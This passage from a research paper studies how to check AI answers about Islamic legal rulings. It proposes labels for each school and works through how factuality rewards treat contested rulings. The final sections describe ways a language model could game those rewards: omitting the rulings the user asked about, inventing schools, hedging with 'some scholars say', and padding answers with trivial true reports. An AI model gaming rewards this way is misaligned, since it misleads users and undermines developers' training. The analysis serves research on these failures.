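Critics could object that "contested" creates false balance by implying that two views are equally well founded when one has little support. Ansari, an AI assistant that answers questions about Islam, has to avoid the same problem. In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report that the assistant has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. It searches the Qur'an and its commentaries, reports about the Prophet, and a legal encyclopedia of about 18,000 pages.

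Ansari's instructions are to emphasise consensus where it exists and to present the main positions objectively when scholars differ. It must not present a minority opinion as mainstream or declare one legitimate position definitively correct. To follow this policy on group prayer, Ansari would first explain that the schools agree on its value, then give each school's ruling.

The policy still allows Ansari to correct mistakes. Kadous and colleagues mention that in mid-2025 ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred step in ablution, the washing before prayer. No verse, report about the Prophet or school of law mentions this practice. The claim isn't contested under the three conditions, and a verifier with the schools' manuals could refute it. In an outside test, Ansari challenged 96.1% of false premises in questions about Islamic law, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. The policy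 can't fully explain this result, because an earlier version of Ansari, built on a different language model, accepted false premises more often. But the result suggests that an assistant can decline to choose between schools and still reject errors.

Cattan and colleagues set out similar rules for answers based on web searches. When sources agree, a model should answer directly without introducing alternative views. It should disregard sources that are probably wrong, and summarise a debate neutrally only when the answers conflict. But they restricted their dataset to safe questions, so it offers no guidance on harmful rulings that a recognised school has documented. Labelling such a ruling "contested" would describe its status without endorsing it, but readers may not notice the difference between description and endorsement, and a developer would need a separate safety policy.

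Some false balance remains even when every position is legitimate. Only one of the four Sunni schools teaches as its main ruling that group prayer is an individual obligation, and readers can't learn that from the label "contested". Adding the number of schools on each side would help, provided nobody treats the count as a vote on which school is right.

### Who decides which positions count?

Whoever writes the list of recognised positions has considerable control over the labels. All four Sunni schools forbid temporary marriage, for example, while the main Shi'i school permits it. The claim "temporary marriage is forbidden" would be labelled "supported" under a list of only Sunni schools and "contested" under the Amman Message's list of eight schools. Ansari's developers have already made such a choice, since its instructions identify it as an assistant in the Sunni tradition.

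Instructions to treat schools fairly do not guarantee a neutral result. Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school on IslamicMMLU's measure of bias between schools.

Someone could also use the list to exclude people on purpose. Khatri and colleagues warn that cheap programs for classifying conflicts could help someone suppress minority viewpoints. A government that recognised only one school could supply a list naming only that school, and every ruling that school's jurists agreed on would be labelled supported or refuted. The documentation condition can exclude people unintentionally, because a community that passes on its rulings by word of mouth may have no manual for a verifier to retrieve.

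Developers of existing verifiers make this choice too. A developer who fills an evidence store with Hanbali books has in effect recognised one school, usually without telling users. A published list at least lets people see who is missing and object, and Kadous and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing Ansari's instructions. But publishing a list doesn't settle who should have the final say. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask whose idea of "principled" is used in their own measure, which scores whether an AI system changes its position for principled reasons.

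### Minority views inside a school

A list of schools can hide disagreement within a school. If the verifier records only each school's main ruling, it will refute the minority Hanbali opinion that a man who wilfully prays alone must repeat the prayer. But if acceptance by a few jurists were enough to make that opinion contested, many other rulings would also count as contested, because many have at least one dissenter. Kadous and colleagues consider it a substantive error to present a minority opinion as mainstream.

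The conditions can apply between schools or within one, as long as the label specifies which. The claim about repeating the prayer is not contested between the schools' main rulings, but it is contested within the Hanbali school if the sources record both opinions and the school recognises the jurists who hold them. An opinion from a single unqualified author would not count at either level. The label "not the main ruling of any of the four schools" would describe a minority opinion with recognised support more accurately than "refuted".

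### A label that omits the answers

A worshipper who sees the label "contested" learns that there is a dispute but not what any school requires. He may be a Shafi'i whose school has a clear answer. He could even take the label to mean that he may do as he likes, although none of the four schools regards group prayer as a matter of indifference.

The label is more useful to a language model that already has the sources. Khatri and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash search results with and without a label for the correct type of conflict, then used the same model to judge the answers. On questions with conflicting opinions, the label raised the share of answers that presented the debate properly from 82.4% to 97.1%. When a program predicted the type, the improvement across all questions was smaller, and a second model used as a judge found no improvement.

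When the verifier labels a claim "contested", it should also give each school's ruling and its source, because readers usually don't have the manuals open. It already had to find both to assign the label.

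## An "attributed-correct" label: verdicts that name the position

When a verifier adds each school's ruling to the label "contested", it has in effect checked the sentence separately against each school's books. It could keep the results as separate verdicts. A claim that names its school would then need only that school's verdict.

Let v(c, p) be the verdict on content c, judged against the sources of position p and given as one of FEVER's three labels. The content is a ruling with any mention of a school removed, such as "praying in congregation is an individual obligation". The verdict is "supported" if the position's own texts teach c, "refuted" if they teach something incompatible with c, and NEI if the evidence store has no text from that position that settles the matter.

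The table fills in v(c, p) for five statements about congregational prayer, using each school's main ruling.

| Content c: praying in congregation is... | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an individual obligation | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Supported |
| a communal obligation | Refuted | Refuted | Supported | Refuted |
| a confirmed sunna | Supported | Supported | Depends on who else attends | Refuted |
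| better than praying alone | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| forbidden | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

One cell has no fixed verdict because, under the Shafi'i commentary that Rabbani cites, group prayer is a confirmed sunna only after enough other people have met the communal duty. If c includes "for a man whose neighbours have already filled the mosque", the verdict is "supported". Unless the content specifies the worshipper and the circumstances, even a single school's books may not settle the verdict.

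### What a row contains

A ruling is a candidate for "contested" if its row has at least one "supported" and at least one "refuted". The verifier must still check that the schools would disagree even if they agreed on the facts, which the row doesn't show. If every cell is "supported", the ruling is agreed by all the schools, and if every cell is "refuted", they all reject it. A single NEI rules out both of these labels but not "contested".

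A verifier needs only one cell to check an attributed claim. "In the Hanbali school, praying in congregation is an individual obligation" is attributed-correct because v(c, Hanbali) is "supported". The same sentence about the Shafi'i school is attributed-incorrect. If the relevant cell is NEI, the claim is also labeled NEI. Comparative claims and claims of consensus require the whole row, so a verifier that has filled in a row can check a ruling in any of the four forms a model might use to state it.

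Nobody can recover the row of verdicts from the word "contested" alone. If all four schools have an answer, 14 of the 16 possible rows contain both verdicts. If NEI is also possible, 50 of 81 do. With the eight schools of the Amman Message and no NEI, 254 of 256 do. For example, the rulings on individual and communal obligation are both contested, but the Shafi'i and Hanbali verdicts are swapped between them. A developer can always derive the word from a stored row, but would have to check the manuals again to answer a Shafi'i's question if only the word had been stored.

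### Where the parts come from

The label appears to be new, but most of its parts already exist. The oldest is in FactBank, a collection of news text that Saurí and Pustejovsky published in 2009. It records how committed each source in a text is to an event having happened. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches that the company said this, but not that it is phasing out the routers. The phasing out is therefore true according to Trurit and unknown according to the writer.

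*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) reuses the pair of source and value for speeches in the Israeli parliament. When a speaker says that Israel has 700,000 pensioners, the pair is the speaker and the value "certain, positive". The value describes how firmly the speaker asserts the figure, not whether the figure is right. FactBank's annotations likewise exclude outside knowledge. A verifier could use such a pair to see that a sentence attributes a ruling to the Hanbalis, but would still have to check a Hanbali book to see whether the attribution is correct.

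Wikipedia's neutrality policy similarly lets editors state as fact that a particular person or group holds an opinion, but not state the opinion itself as fact. For example, editors can write that Hanbali jurists say group prayer is an individual obligation, but they should not write that it is one.

The closest precedent for a whole row is the program in *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026), built to show why people with different political outlooks disagree. It has profiles of six worldviews: libertarian, religious-conservative, ecological social-democrat, populist-nationalist, communist and neo-reactionary. The program first tests whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, then tests the conclusion against each worldview's principles, and finally compares the results across worldviews. A universal basic income, for example, fits the social democrats' commitment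 to collective welfare but conflicts with the libertarians' view of property.

The comparison relies on the variance of the worldviews' scores, which, like the word "contested", doesn't show which worldviews accept a claim and which reject it. Suppose each school scored 1 for accepting a ruling and 0 for rejecting it. By TruthSplit's thresholds, the ruling that group prayer is an individual obligation would show "moderate disagreement", and so would a ruling that three schools accepted and only the Hanbalis rejected.

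TruthSplit also depends on how accurately its profiles describe the worldviews, and the evidence for their accuracy is weak. Each profile has scores on 16 ideological dimensions. Three philosophy students rated how important each dimension was to each worldview, and their ratings correlated only 0.33 with the profiles' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students also differed from one another by five or more points on a ten-point scale in 39% of cases. Stieger and colleagues left the correctness of the program's reasoning for later work. All the study's participants called themselves politically centrist, so no committed libertarian or communist judged whether the program had described their view fairly.

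A school of law is easier to represent because its jurists have written down their rulings. The students had no agreed book on what a libertarian must think about authority or tradition, but a verifier can look up rulings on prayer in Hanbali manuals. So v(c, p) should come from a position's texts, not from a developer's summary of its values.

### Checking an attributed ruling

The verifier first finds the position, which the sentence may name or only imply. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a program that extracts claims from answers and has a sensible rule for implied context. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning. It can also put inferred context in square brackets to show that the words were not in the original.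 After a sentence about Hanbali jurists, it could write "[In the Hanbali school,] missing congregational prayer without an excuse is a sin."

Claimify sets a sentence aside if readers would probably not agree on what it means. One of its examples says that sustainable manufacturing, "as emphasized by" two people, is critical for success. The two people may have said that it is critical, or the writer may have added this. "Congregational prayer, as emphasised by Hanbali jurists, is an individual obligation" has the same problem, and a verifier should not guess whether the ruling is the jurists' or the writer's.

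Once the verifier has a position, it searches that position's own texts. It needs a record of which school each text belongs to, and it must detect when an author is describing another school. For instance, Ibn Qudamah's passage on group prayer is direct evidence of a Hanbali jurist's view but only second-hand evidence of Malik's. FactBank's pairs would help because they attach each statement to the person who makes it.

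The verifier then compares the ruling with the text. *SEVA* (2026) describes a verifier that compares a claim with a single source and labels it "Attributable" or "Not Attributable". In one example, the claim mentions participants from 12 countries but the source gives 8, so the claim is not attributable. These labels are close to attributed-correct, but "Not Attributable" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it lacks evidence for. The labels also apply to only one document, which may not represent a whole school.

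Language models are only moderately good at this comparison. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight models 624 pairs of claims and cited sources, many with deliberate errors. The models' F1 scores for recognising a supporting source ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The test was designed to be hard, with only 18.4% of the sources supporting their claims. It also distinguished support from relevance. For example, a calculus textbook is relevant to the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but refutes it because the series is infinite. Similarly, a Hanbali chapter on group prayer is relevant to the claim that Hanbalis merely recommend such prayer, but refutes it.

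A model may also confuse who believes a claim with whether the claim is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models tested on false beliefs answered correctly about 80.7% of the time when the belief belonged to a third party, compared with 54.4% when it belonged to the user. Newer models may do better, but a verifier that considers a ruling mistaken could still mark an accurate report of it as wrong, so its instructions should limit the check to what the school teaches.

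Finally, the verifier checks the report's scope, which includes who the duty applies to and how many of the school's jurists hold the view. "In the Hanbali school, everyone must pray in congregation" names the right school and the right kind of duty, but the duty covers only free adult men who are able to attend. A verifier that matched just the words "Hanbali" and "obligation" would miss either kind of error.

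### The cost of a strict attribution check

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a rule meant to prevent careless verdicts on attributed claims. When the verifier supports or refutes a claim containing a reporting expression, such as "said", "declared" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. If it finds that they do not, it can replace the verdict with NEI.

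In the main test of 293 claims, the review examined 15 verdicts and withheld ten. Seven of those ten had been correct. The rule turned one wrong verdict into a correct abstention, and the other two would have been wrong whether or not they were withheld.

Two of the seven lost verdicts had nothing to do with attribution. One was on the claim that the first coronavirus case in a Wisconsin county "had been declared" as of March 11, 2020. The other was on the claim that a share of revenue "goes to states", where the program mistook "states" for a verb of speech.

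The review was one of several validation rules that together reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65 and made almost no difference on the claims based on Wikipedia. The attribution review caused most of the losses. The two other rules that changed verdicts in this test together lost three correct verdicts and gained four. The experiment used one fairly small model, and a stronger one might review attributions more reliably, but searching for particular words would still be a poor way to find them.

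The rule also suits a politician's speech better than a school's doctrine. "According to the Hanbalis" would trigger a review, but "in the Hanbali school" would not, because it contains none of the listed expressions. Any review would then check when the statement was made, although a doctrine jurists have taught for centuries has no single date. For a school, the review should check whether the passages establish the position, its ruling and the scope of that ruling.

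### Attributions lost in splitting

None of these checks can help if the verifier never receives the school's name. Programs that split answers into atomic claims treat attributions very differently, and some remove them on purpose. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes a program that divides "Obama announced that he would resign his Senate seat" into the resignation and the announcement. It marks the resignation as the core and the announcement as context, because what people say is usually more informative than the fact that they said it. The program keeps the two parts linked, but a verifier that took only the core would lose the attribution from every attributed ruling.

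Other programs require the model to keep the source of a claim. Under Claimify's instructions, preserving who said something is critical, so the model must not extract "transparent communication is important" from "John highlights the importance of transparent communication". The program in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists the relationships in a sentence, including attribution, before it writes any claims, and has to preserve them.

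It is less clear whether such instructions work for rulings. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) instructs its splitter to keep reporting verbs, and measures how well it does so with a list of 27 words such as "said", "claimed" and "argued". Coverage of attributions was 0.95 to 0.97 by this measure, and 0.98 to 0.99 when a language model judged it. But the list lacks "according to", "hold", "regard" and "teach", which writers commonly use to report a school's doctrine. A high score on the list is therefore weak evidence that the splitter keeps the attribution in sentences that begin "according to the Hanbalis".

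CREDENCE's check for missing names also has a gap, because it counts a name or date as preserved if it appears in at least one of the new claims. Tran and colleagues give the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." After splitting, only the claim about the crash includes the time, yet the split passes the check. "According to the Hanbalis, group prayer is an individual obligation, and missing it without an excuse is a sin" would also pass if the splitter kept "the Hanbalis" in the first claim and dropped it from the second.

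A better test is whether the missing words would change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson compare a claim with a version that includes as much context as possible, and check each against its own evidence. In their example, a podcast guest supports government regulation of electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A search for evidence on that claim might turn up his opposition to regulating something else.

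This test would detect the missing school in the claim about sin if the evidence store held Shafi'i books. If the store held only Hanbali books, they would support both versions, and the test would not detect the omission. The test should therefore run on a store that covers every school.

The safest solution is to store the position separately from the sentence. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for answers about videos. Its annotators deleted phrases such as "The video shows" but gave each fact its own timestamp, so a reader could still find the source. A splitter for religious answers could return pairs of c and p, copying the school to every claim the attribution covers. Deciding which claims an attribution covers would still be difficult. Goldin's three annotators labelled the same 100 parliamentary sentences and agreed on which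 claims each contained for only 65 of them.

### "Some scholars say"

An answer can also keep its attribution but be almost impossible to refute. "Some scholars say that c" is supported if v(c, p) is "supported" for at least one scholar. To refute it, a verifier would have to show that no scholar has ever held the view, but no evidence store covers every scholar.

The four schools' manuals refute "praying in congregation is forbidden". They do not refute "some scholars say that praying in congregation is forbidden", because someone outside the schools may have said it. The verifier can at best label the second claim NEI. A model could therefore keep almost any false ruling from being refuted by adding "some scholars say" before it.

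Existing filters may even encourage vague attribution. Claimify's instructions list "Technological progress should be inclusive" as a sentence with nothing to verify, but accept a sentence about what "some economists" anticipate and others predict. They class "some" and "others" as vague, which is allowed, rather than ambiguous. Goldin and colleagues' scheme at least makes the vagueness visible by marking "many" and "others" as hedges and using a separate value for agents that no reader could identify.

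A verifier could use such marks to withhold "attributed-correct" from any claim that does not name a position or a limited group. "At least one of the four Sunni schools forbids praying in congregation" is acceptable because it can be refuted by checking four manuals. Vague wording is sometimes honest, as in the An-Najah fatwa, which reports two views without linking either to a school. If the verifier finds out who holds each view, it can supply the names. Otherwise the claim should stay at NEI, even though it may well be true.

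### Divided schools and rare opinions

The notation v(c, p) allows a position only one answer, but schools are often divided. The Hanbali books contain both support for and refutation of the claim that a man who deliberately prays alone must repeat the prayer, so none of the three labels fits.

The verifier can solve this by making p narrower. It can give one verdict for "the main Hanbali ruling" and another for "a minority of Hanbali jurists", or name a specific jurist or book. A jurist's name may also need a date. For example, al-Ghazali changed his mind about whether every disputed question has a right answer, so "according to al-Ghazali" can be correct for one period and wrong for another. For most users, the school's main ruling is probably enough detail, as long as the verdict identifies it as the main ruling.

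Accurate attribution can also mislead. "Some Hanbali jurists hold that a man who wilfully prays alone must repeat the prayer" is attributed-correct. A worshipper who reads only this sentence may repeat years of prayers, unaware that most Hanbalis consider them valid. Adding "a minority" to the verdict would help. Wikipedia's policy similarly requires editors to give views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources.

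An answer can also leave out the rulings of other schools. If a user in Indonesia, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, asks whether he must go to the mosque, an answer that gives only the Hanbali ruling is attributed-correct but quite unhelpful. No label on a single claim can catch this, because the claim contains no error. The verifier would have to compare the whole answer with the row and with the user's question.

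### The charge of relativism

A believer may object that v(c, p) turns God's law into a matter of opinion, because a verdict that changes with the school seems to imply that a ruling is true for Hanbalis and false for everyone else. A Hanbali who thinks God requires every able man to join the congregation does not believe this, and could fairly complain about a computer program built on that assumption.

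But v(c, p) means that the position's texts teach c, not that c is "true for p", and a person of any faith or none can check what the texts teach. Our Hanbali can agree with every cell in the table, including the three that record other schools rejecting his ruling, and still think those schools are mistaken. FactBank does not treat truth as relative either. In its example, the phasing out of routers is true according to the company and unknown according to the writer, but whether the company is actually phasing them out does not depend on the source.

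A realist could add a column to the table for what God requires, though the verifier would have to enter NEI there for group prayer. But the word "correct" in the label is a weakness, because a hurried reader could take it as approval of the ruling. "Accurately reported" would be safer to show to users.

The objection is still partly right. A program that states the date of the Los Angeles riots without qualification but answers every question about duty with "according to the Hanbalis" may suggest that religion contains only opinions. A worshipper may also just want to know what to do, without a survey of four schools. An assistant for Hanbali users could reasonably use v(c, Hanbali) as its default verdict and tell them so, without requiring anyone to accept that all the schools are equally right.

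Naming the position should not excuse ordinary factual errors either. Suppose an answer says, "According to one website, the Rodney King riots began in June." If the website gives that date, the report is accurate but the date is wrong. The verifier should give one verdict on the report and another on the date. For a disputed ruling, it can give a verdict on the report and withhold one on the ruling itself.

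## How the labels would change factuality rewards

Developers can reward a verifier for returning the right verdict label, and they can use the verifier's labels to reward the language model that writes the answers. Both rewards have to account for a "contested" label, because the answering model can't learn from a label that the verifier never returns.

No published training run appears to have used a "contested" label, or a separate verdict for each position, to reward an answering model. The closest precedents are training runs for verifiers. The answering-model calculations below apply published formulas to an invented answer, so they are not experimental results.

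### Training the verifier

In *Veri-R1* (2025), He, Qian and colleagues trained language models to search for evidence and choose one of FEVER's three labels. A model earns two points for the correct label, up to one for its choice of evidence and one for following the output format. The evidence score is the number of passages that both the model and the annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. For "supported" and "refuted", the model gets both label points only if it found all the annotators' passages.

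Suppose a training example labels the bare ruling "praying in congregation is an individual obligation" as "supported", with one Hanbali passage as evidence. A verifier that cites the passage and answers "supported" earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. If it also cites a Shafi'i passage, its evidence score drops to one half and its total to 3.5. If it cites both passages and answers "not enough information" (NEI) because they don't settle the matter, it earns only 1.5. Examples like this would train a verifier to stop searching after it finds one school's book. The formula would work well if annotators listed both passages as evidence and used the label "contested".

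Such an example might not survive data preparation. He et al. kept only claims for which GPT-4o's label and evidence exactly matched the annotators', about 70%, partly to remove ambiguous claims. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would also remove a bare ruling if GPT-4o's label took account of the other schools and the annotators' label did not.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, trained verifiers with AVeriTeC's four labels, which include "conflicting evidence". The verifiers earn rewards for their questions and the answers they find, as well as for their verdicts. The version built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% when only the verdict earned a reward. A correct verdict earns one point whatever the label, so a verifier loses little of this reward by ignoring the rare conflict label, as in the AVeriTeC competitions.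 A developer who wanted a verifier to recognise contested rulings would need many more examples of them, or a larger reward for getting them right.

It would be better to reward each school's verdict separately, using the values v(c, p), the verdict on content c in the texts of position p. A verifier that swapped the Shafi'i and Hanbali verdicts on individual obligation would still get full marks for the label "contested", because the ruling is contested. With one mark per school, it would get two out of four.

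### Three rewards for the answering model

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward an answer with

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the verifier supports. W is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. The developer chooses their weights, λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

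The verdicts in this formula come from VeriScore. Song and colleagues define a claim as inconclusive if the evidence leaves part of it unsettled, or both supports and contradicts part of it. They then merge inconclusive claims with contradicted ones under the label "unsupported". This made little difference in their data, because annotators found evidence on both sides for only seven of 320 claims.

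*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's instructions accept information that the documents do not mention and do not count omissions as factual errors, but they do count naming the wrong source or speaker as an error.

The third reward comes from *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A verifier gives each claim a number h between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and the claim's score is r = 2h − 1. The factual reward is the average of these scores, each multiplied by a reliability weight. *FARCA* applies this reward to the claims in a model's reasoning and checks the final answer separately, so using it on the answer's claims is an adaptation.

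| Reward | No relevant evidence | Evidence against the claim | Evidence on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | Adds to T but not to F | Adds to T but not to F | Adds to T but not to F |
| Binary | No effect | The whole answer gets 0 | The whole answer gets 0 if the verifier sees a contradiction |
| FARCA | Zero if h is 0.5, negative if h is lower | Negative | Positive, zero or negative, depending on h |

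FARCA is meant to assign zero to a neutral verdict. But h measures support, so a verifier could reasonably give a low value to a claim the evidence never mentions. The claim would then lose points as if the evidence had contradicted it.

### An answer with ten claims

Suppose a user asks whether he has to pray in congregation. The model's answer contains eight undisputed claims and two bare rulings, "praying in congregation is an individual obligation" and "missing it without an excuse is a sin". The verifier labels the eight claims "supported", but it finds Hanbali and Shafi'i texts that conflict on the rulings, so it labels both "unsupported".

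The share of supported claims is 8/10 with the two rulings and 8/8 if the model drops them. The formula from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives 8/11, or 0.727, with the rulings and 8/9, or 0.889, without them. The number of supported claims, F, is eight in both cases, so the detail term is the same.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to reproduce five training methods, reports that the released code sets the detail weight to zero and the relevance weight to 0.1. The dropped rulings were the answer to the user's question, but dropping them gains 0.162, so the shorter answer scores higher even if it loses the whole relevance bonus.

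The next table recalculates the score under other wordings and scoring rules. It leaves out the detail and relevance terms.

| The two rulings | Scoring rule | Share supported | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Unsupported | 8/10 | 0.727 |
| Left out | None needed | 8/8 | 0.889 |
| Attributed to the Hanbalis, with Hanbali texts in the store | Supported | 10/10 | 0.909 |
| Attributed to the Hanbalis, without Hanbali texts | Unsupported | 8/10 | 0.727 |
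| Bare | Contested, excluded from the count | 8/8 | 0.889 |
| Bare | Contested, half credit each | 9/10 | 0.818 |
| Bare | Contested, minus one each | 6/10 | 0.545 |

If the verifier has the right books, attributing the ruling to its tradition scores 0.020 higher than leaving the ruling out. This difference comes entirely from the 1 in the denominator, since the shares are equal without it. If the verifier lacks the books, a correct attribution scores no better than stating the ruling without one.

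With half credit, the model would still score higher by dropping the rulings. Adding a claim raises F/(T + 1) only if the claim's credit is higher than the answer's current score, here 0.889. If the verifier had supported only four of the other eight claims, the answer would score 4/9, or 0.444, and adding two half-credited rulings would raise it to 5/11, or 0.455. Half credit would thus reward adding bare rulings only when the answer scores below 0.5 without them.

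Two papers give an intermediate score to a model that admits it doesn't know. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) gives 1 for an answer that the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raises the expected reward only if the model is right more than half the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 1, −1 and an adjustable value. Both rewards apply to a single answer, so the break-even point does not depend on the quality of other claims. A bare ruling sounds certain, so giving it the intermediate score would reward nearly the opposite of admitting ignorance.

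The size of the reward gap between omitting rulings and stating them bare may not matter much either. Many factuality methods, including the binary reward and FARCA, use GRPO, a training algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers in a group omit the rulings and half state them bare, the first half get +1 and the second half get −1, whether bare rulings earn half credit or none. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, half credit would weaken the incentive to omit rulings but not reverse it.

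Penalizing contested claims makes an unattributed ruling the worst choice, leaving the model to either attribute the ruling to a tradition or omit it. Excluding contested claims from the score gives the model no reason to omit them, and attribution still scores slightly higher. Exclusion is probably the safer default because a verifier's mistaken "contested" label then does less damage.

But exclusion can teach the model to delete a school's name if the evidence store is incomplete. Suppose the two rulings are correct reports of Maliki doctrine and the store has books from every school except the Maliki. If the answer attributes the rulings to the Maliki school, the verifier finds no support for them and the answer scores 0.727. If the answer omits the attribution, the verifier finds from the other schools' books that the rulings are contested and excludes them, and the answer scores 0.889.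 To prevent this, a developer should also exclude attributed claims about any school whose books the store lacks.

### The same answer under the other two rewards

If the verifier treats the Shafi'i text as a contradiction, the binary reward gives the original answer 0, and the eight correct claims get no credit. If the store has only Hanbali texts, the same answer gets 1. An answer that drops the rulings also gets 1. So does an answer that attributes them to the Hanbalis, whether or not the store has Hanbali books, as long as the verifier does not mistake another school's text for a contradiction.

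Excluding contested claims would restore the original answer's score to 1, and penalising them would keep it at 0. Half credit has no obvious meaning in a binary reward, though a developer could give the whole answer 0.5.

The binary reward is therefore fairer than the share of supported claims when books are missing. But it never scores attributing a claim higher than omitting it. When every answer in a group gets 1, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

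In this method, a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model protects detail. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made that penalty too weak, their model learned to give short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, training cut the number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. For rulings, though, the same selectivity could remove the useful part of an answer, because a verifier that marks bare rulings as contradicted gives the model the same reason to drop them as to drop false dates.

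If each undisputed claim gets +1 and all the reliability weights are 1, the answer's FARCA score is 0.8 when the verifier labels the rulings neutral and 0.6 when it labels them contradicted. The score is 1 if the model omits the rulings, or if it attributes them and the store contains the right books.

To calculate a claim's reliability weight, the program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. A large change in the score r means the verdict depended on identifiable evidence, so the claim gets a high weight. With the settings Xie and colleagues used, the weight is the logistic function of (Δ − 0.16)/0.2, where Δ is the change in r.

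Suppose a store has one Hanbali sentence and one Shafi'i sentence, and a verifier gives the bare ruling h = 0.9. If removing the Hanbali sentence lowers h to 0.1, then r changes from 0.8 to −0.8, Δ is 1.6 and the weight is above 0.99. The program treats the verdict as highly reliable, although it depended on which school's sentence the verifier followed. If the store had several equivalent Hanbali sentences, removing one might leave h unchanged, and the weight would then be only 0.31. Verifiers were more accurate on ordinary factual claims with a larger Δ, which gives the method some support for such claims, but it does not measure whether another school disagrees.

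FARCA applies each claim's score mainly to the words that express the claim, which would suit rulings well. A penalty for omitting the school would fall mainly on the ruling and have little effect on the eight correct claims around it.

### Errors in the verdicts

Rewards also depend on how often the verifier is right. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A model trained on such verdicts would often lose credit for claims that the evidence supports, and it could raise its score by leaving them out.

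These percentages do not give the error rate for rulings, because the claims came from biographies and general questions, and the sample contained roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. The audit would also have missed the problem with bare rulings, because annotators chose "cannot tell from evidence" when sources conflicted, and the analysis counted that as unsupported. If VeriScore rejected the bare ruling on group prayer because the schools' books disagree, the annotators would have confirmed its verdict.

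When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies in the same study against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Attributed rulings would probably be at least as sensitive to the choice of evidence, because a verifier may need a particular school's manual to check them.

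### Gaming the reward through attribution

If a model earns full credit for accurately reporting what a source says, it can raise its score by attributing every claim to a source, even a false date for the Los Angeles riots. The reward should therefore depend on the report's accuracy alone only when the model is reporting a ruling. When it is reporting a claim about an event, the reward should also depend on the separate verdict on that event.

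A model could also invent a school. No book contradicts the doctrine of a school that doesn't exist, so the answer would still get 1 under the binary reward. "Some scholars say" works in much the same way. Under the share of supported claims, two invented attributions would reduce the score to 0.727, the same as two bare rulings. If the developer excluded every attributed claim that lacked evidence, the score would be 0.889, the same as if the model had omitted the claims, so it would not be penalised for misleading the user. A list of recognised positions solves most of this problem, because the verifier can count an attribution to an unlisted school as unsupported. However, accurate reports about a real but unlisted school would also lose credit.

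Attributing a ruling to the wrong school is harder to prevent. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a refuted attribution scores zero, and so does one without evidence. A model that guesses the wrong school is therefore penalized no more than one that reports a genuine ruling too obscure to verify. A negative score for refuted attributions would separate the two cases.

A lenient verifier would make all of these problems worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, one judge model accepted 70–80% of the answers given before training, many of them wrong. The models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question. A model trained with a verifier that accepted most attributions could similarly learn to attach a school's name to any ruling.

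### Padding with safe reports

A model can also add reports that are true, easy to verify and of little use. The earlier table of five statements about group prayer and four schools has 19 cells with a definite verdict. Each can be turned into a true sentence, such as "the Maliki school does not forbid praying in congregation". An answer with the eight undisputed claims and all 19 reports would score 27/28, or 0.964, compared with 0.909 for the answer that gives the two Hanbali rulings. If the developer used the detail term, the gap would be wider.

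Rewards of this kind already encourage irrelevant facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the relevance term because an early version of their model responded to a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Amatya's team trained a model with the same type of reward and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. The reward rose with the number of such claims. In one case, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer and then described what garden designers do, which earned 0.93 on the factual term.

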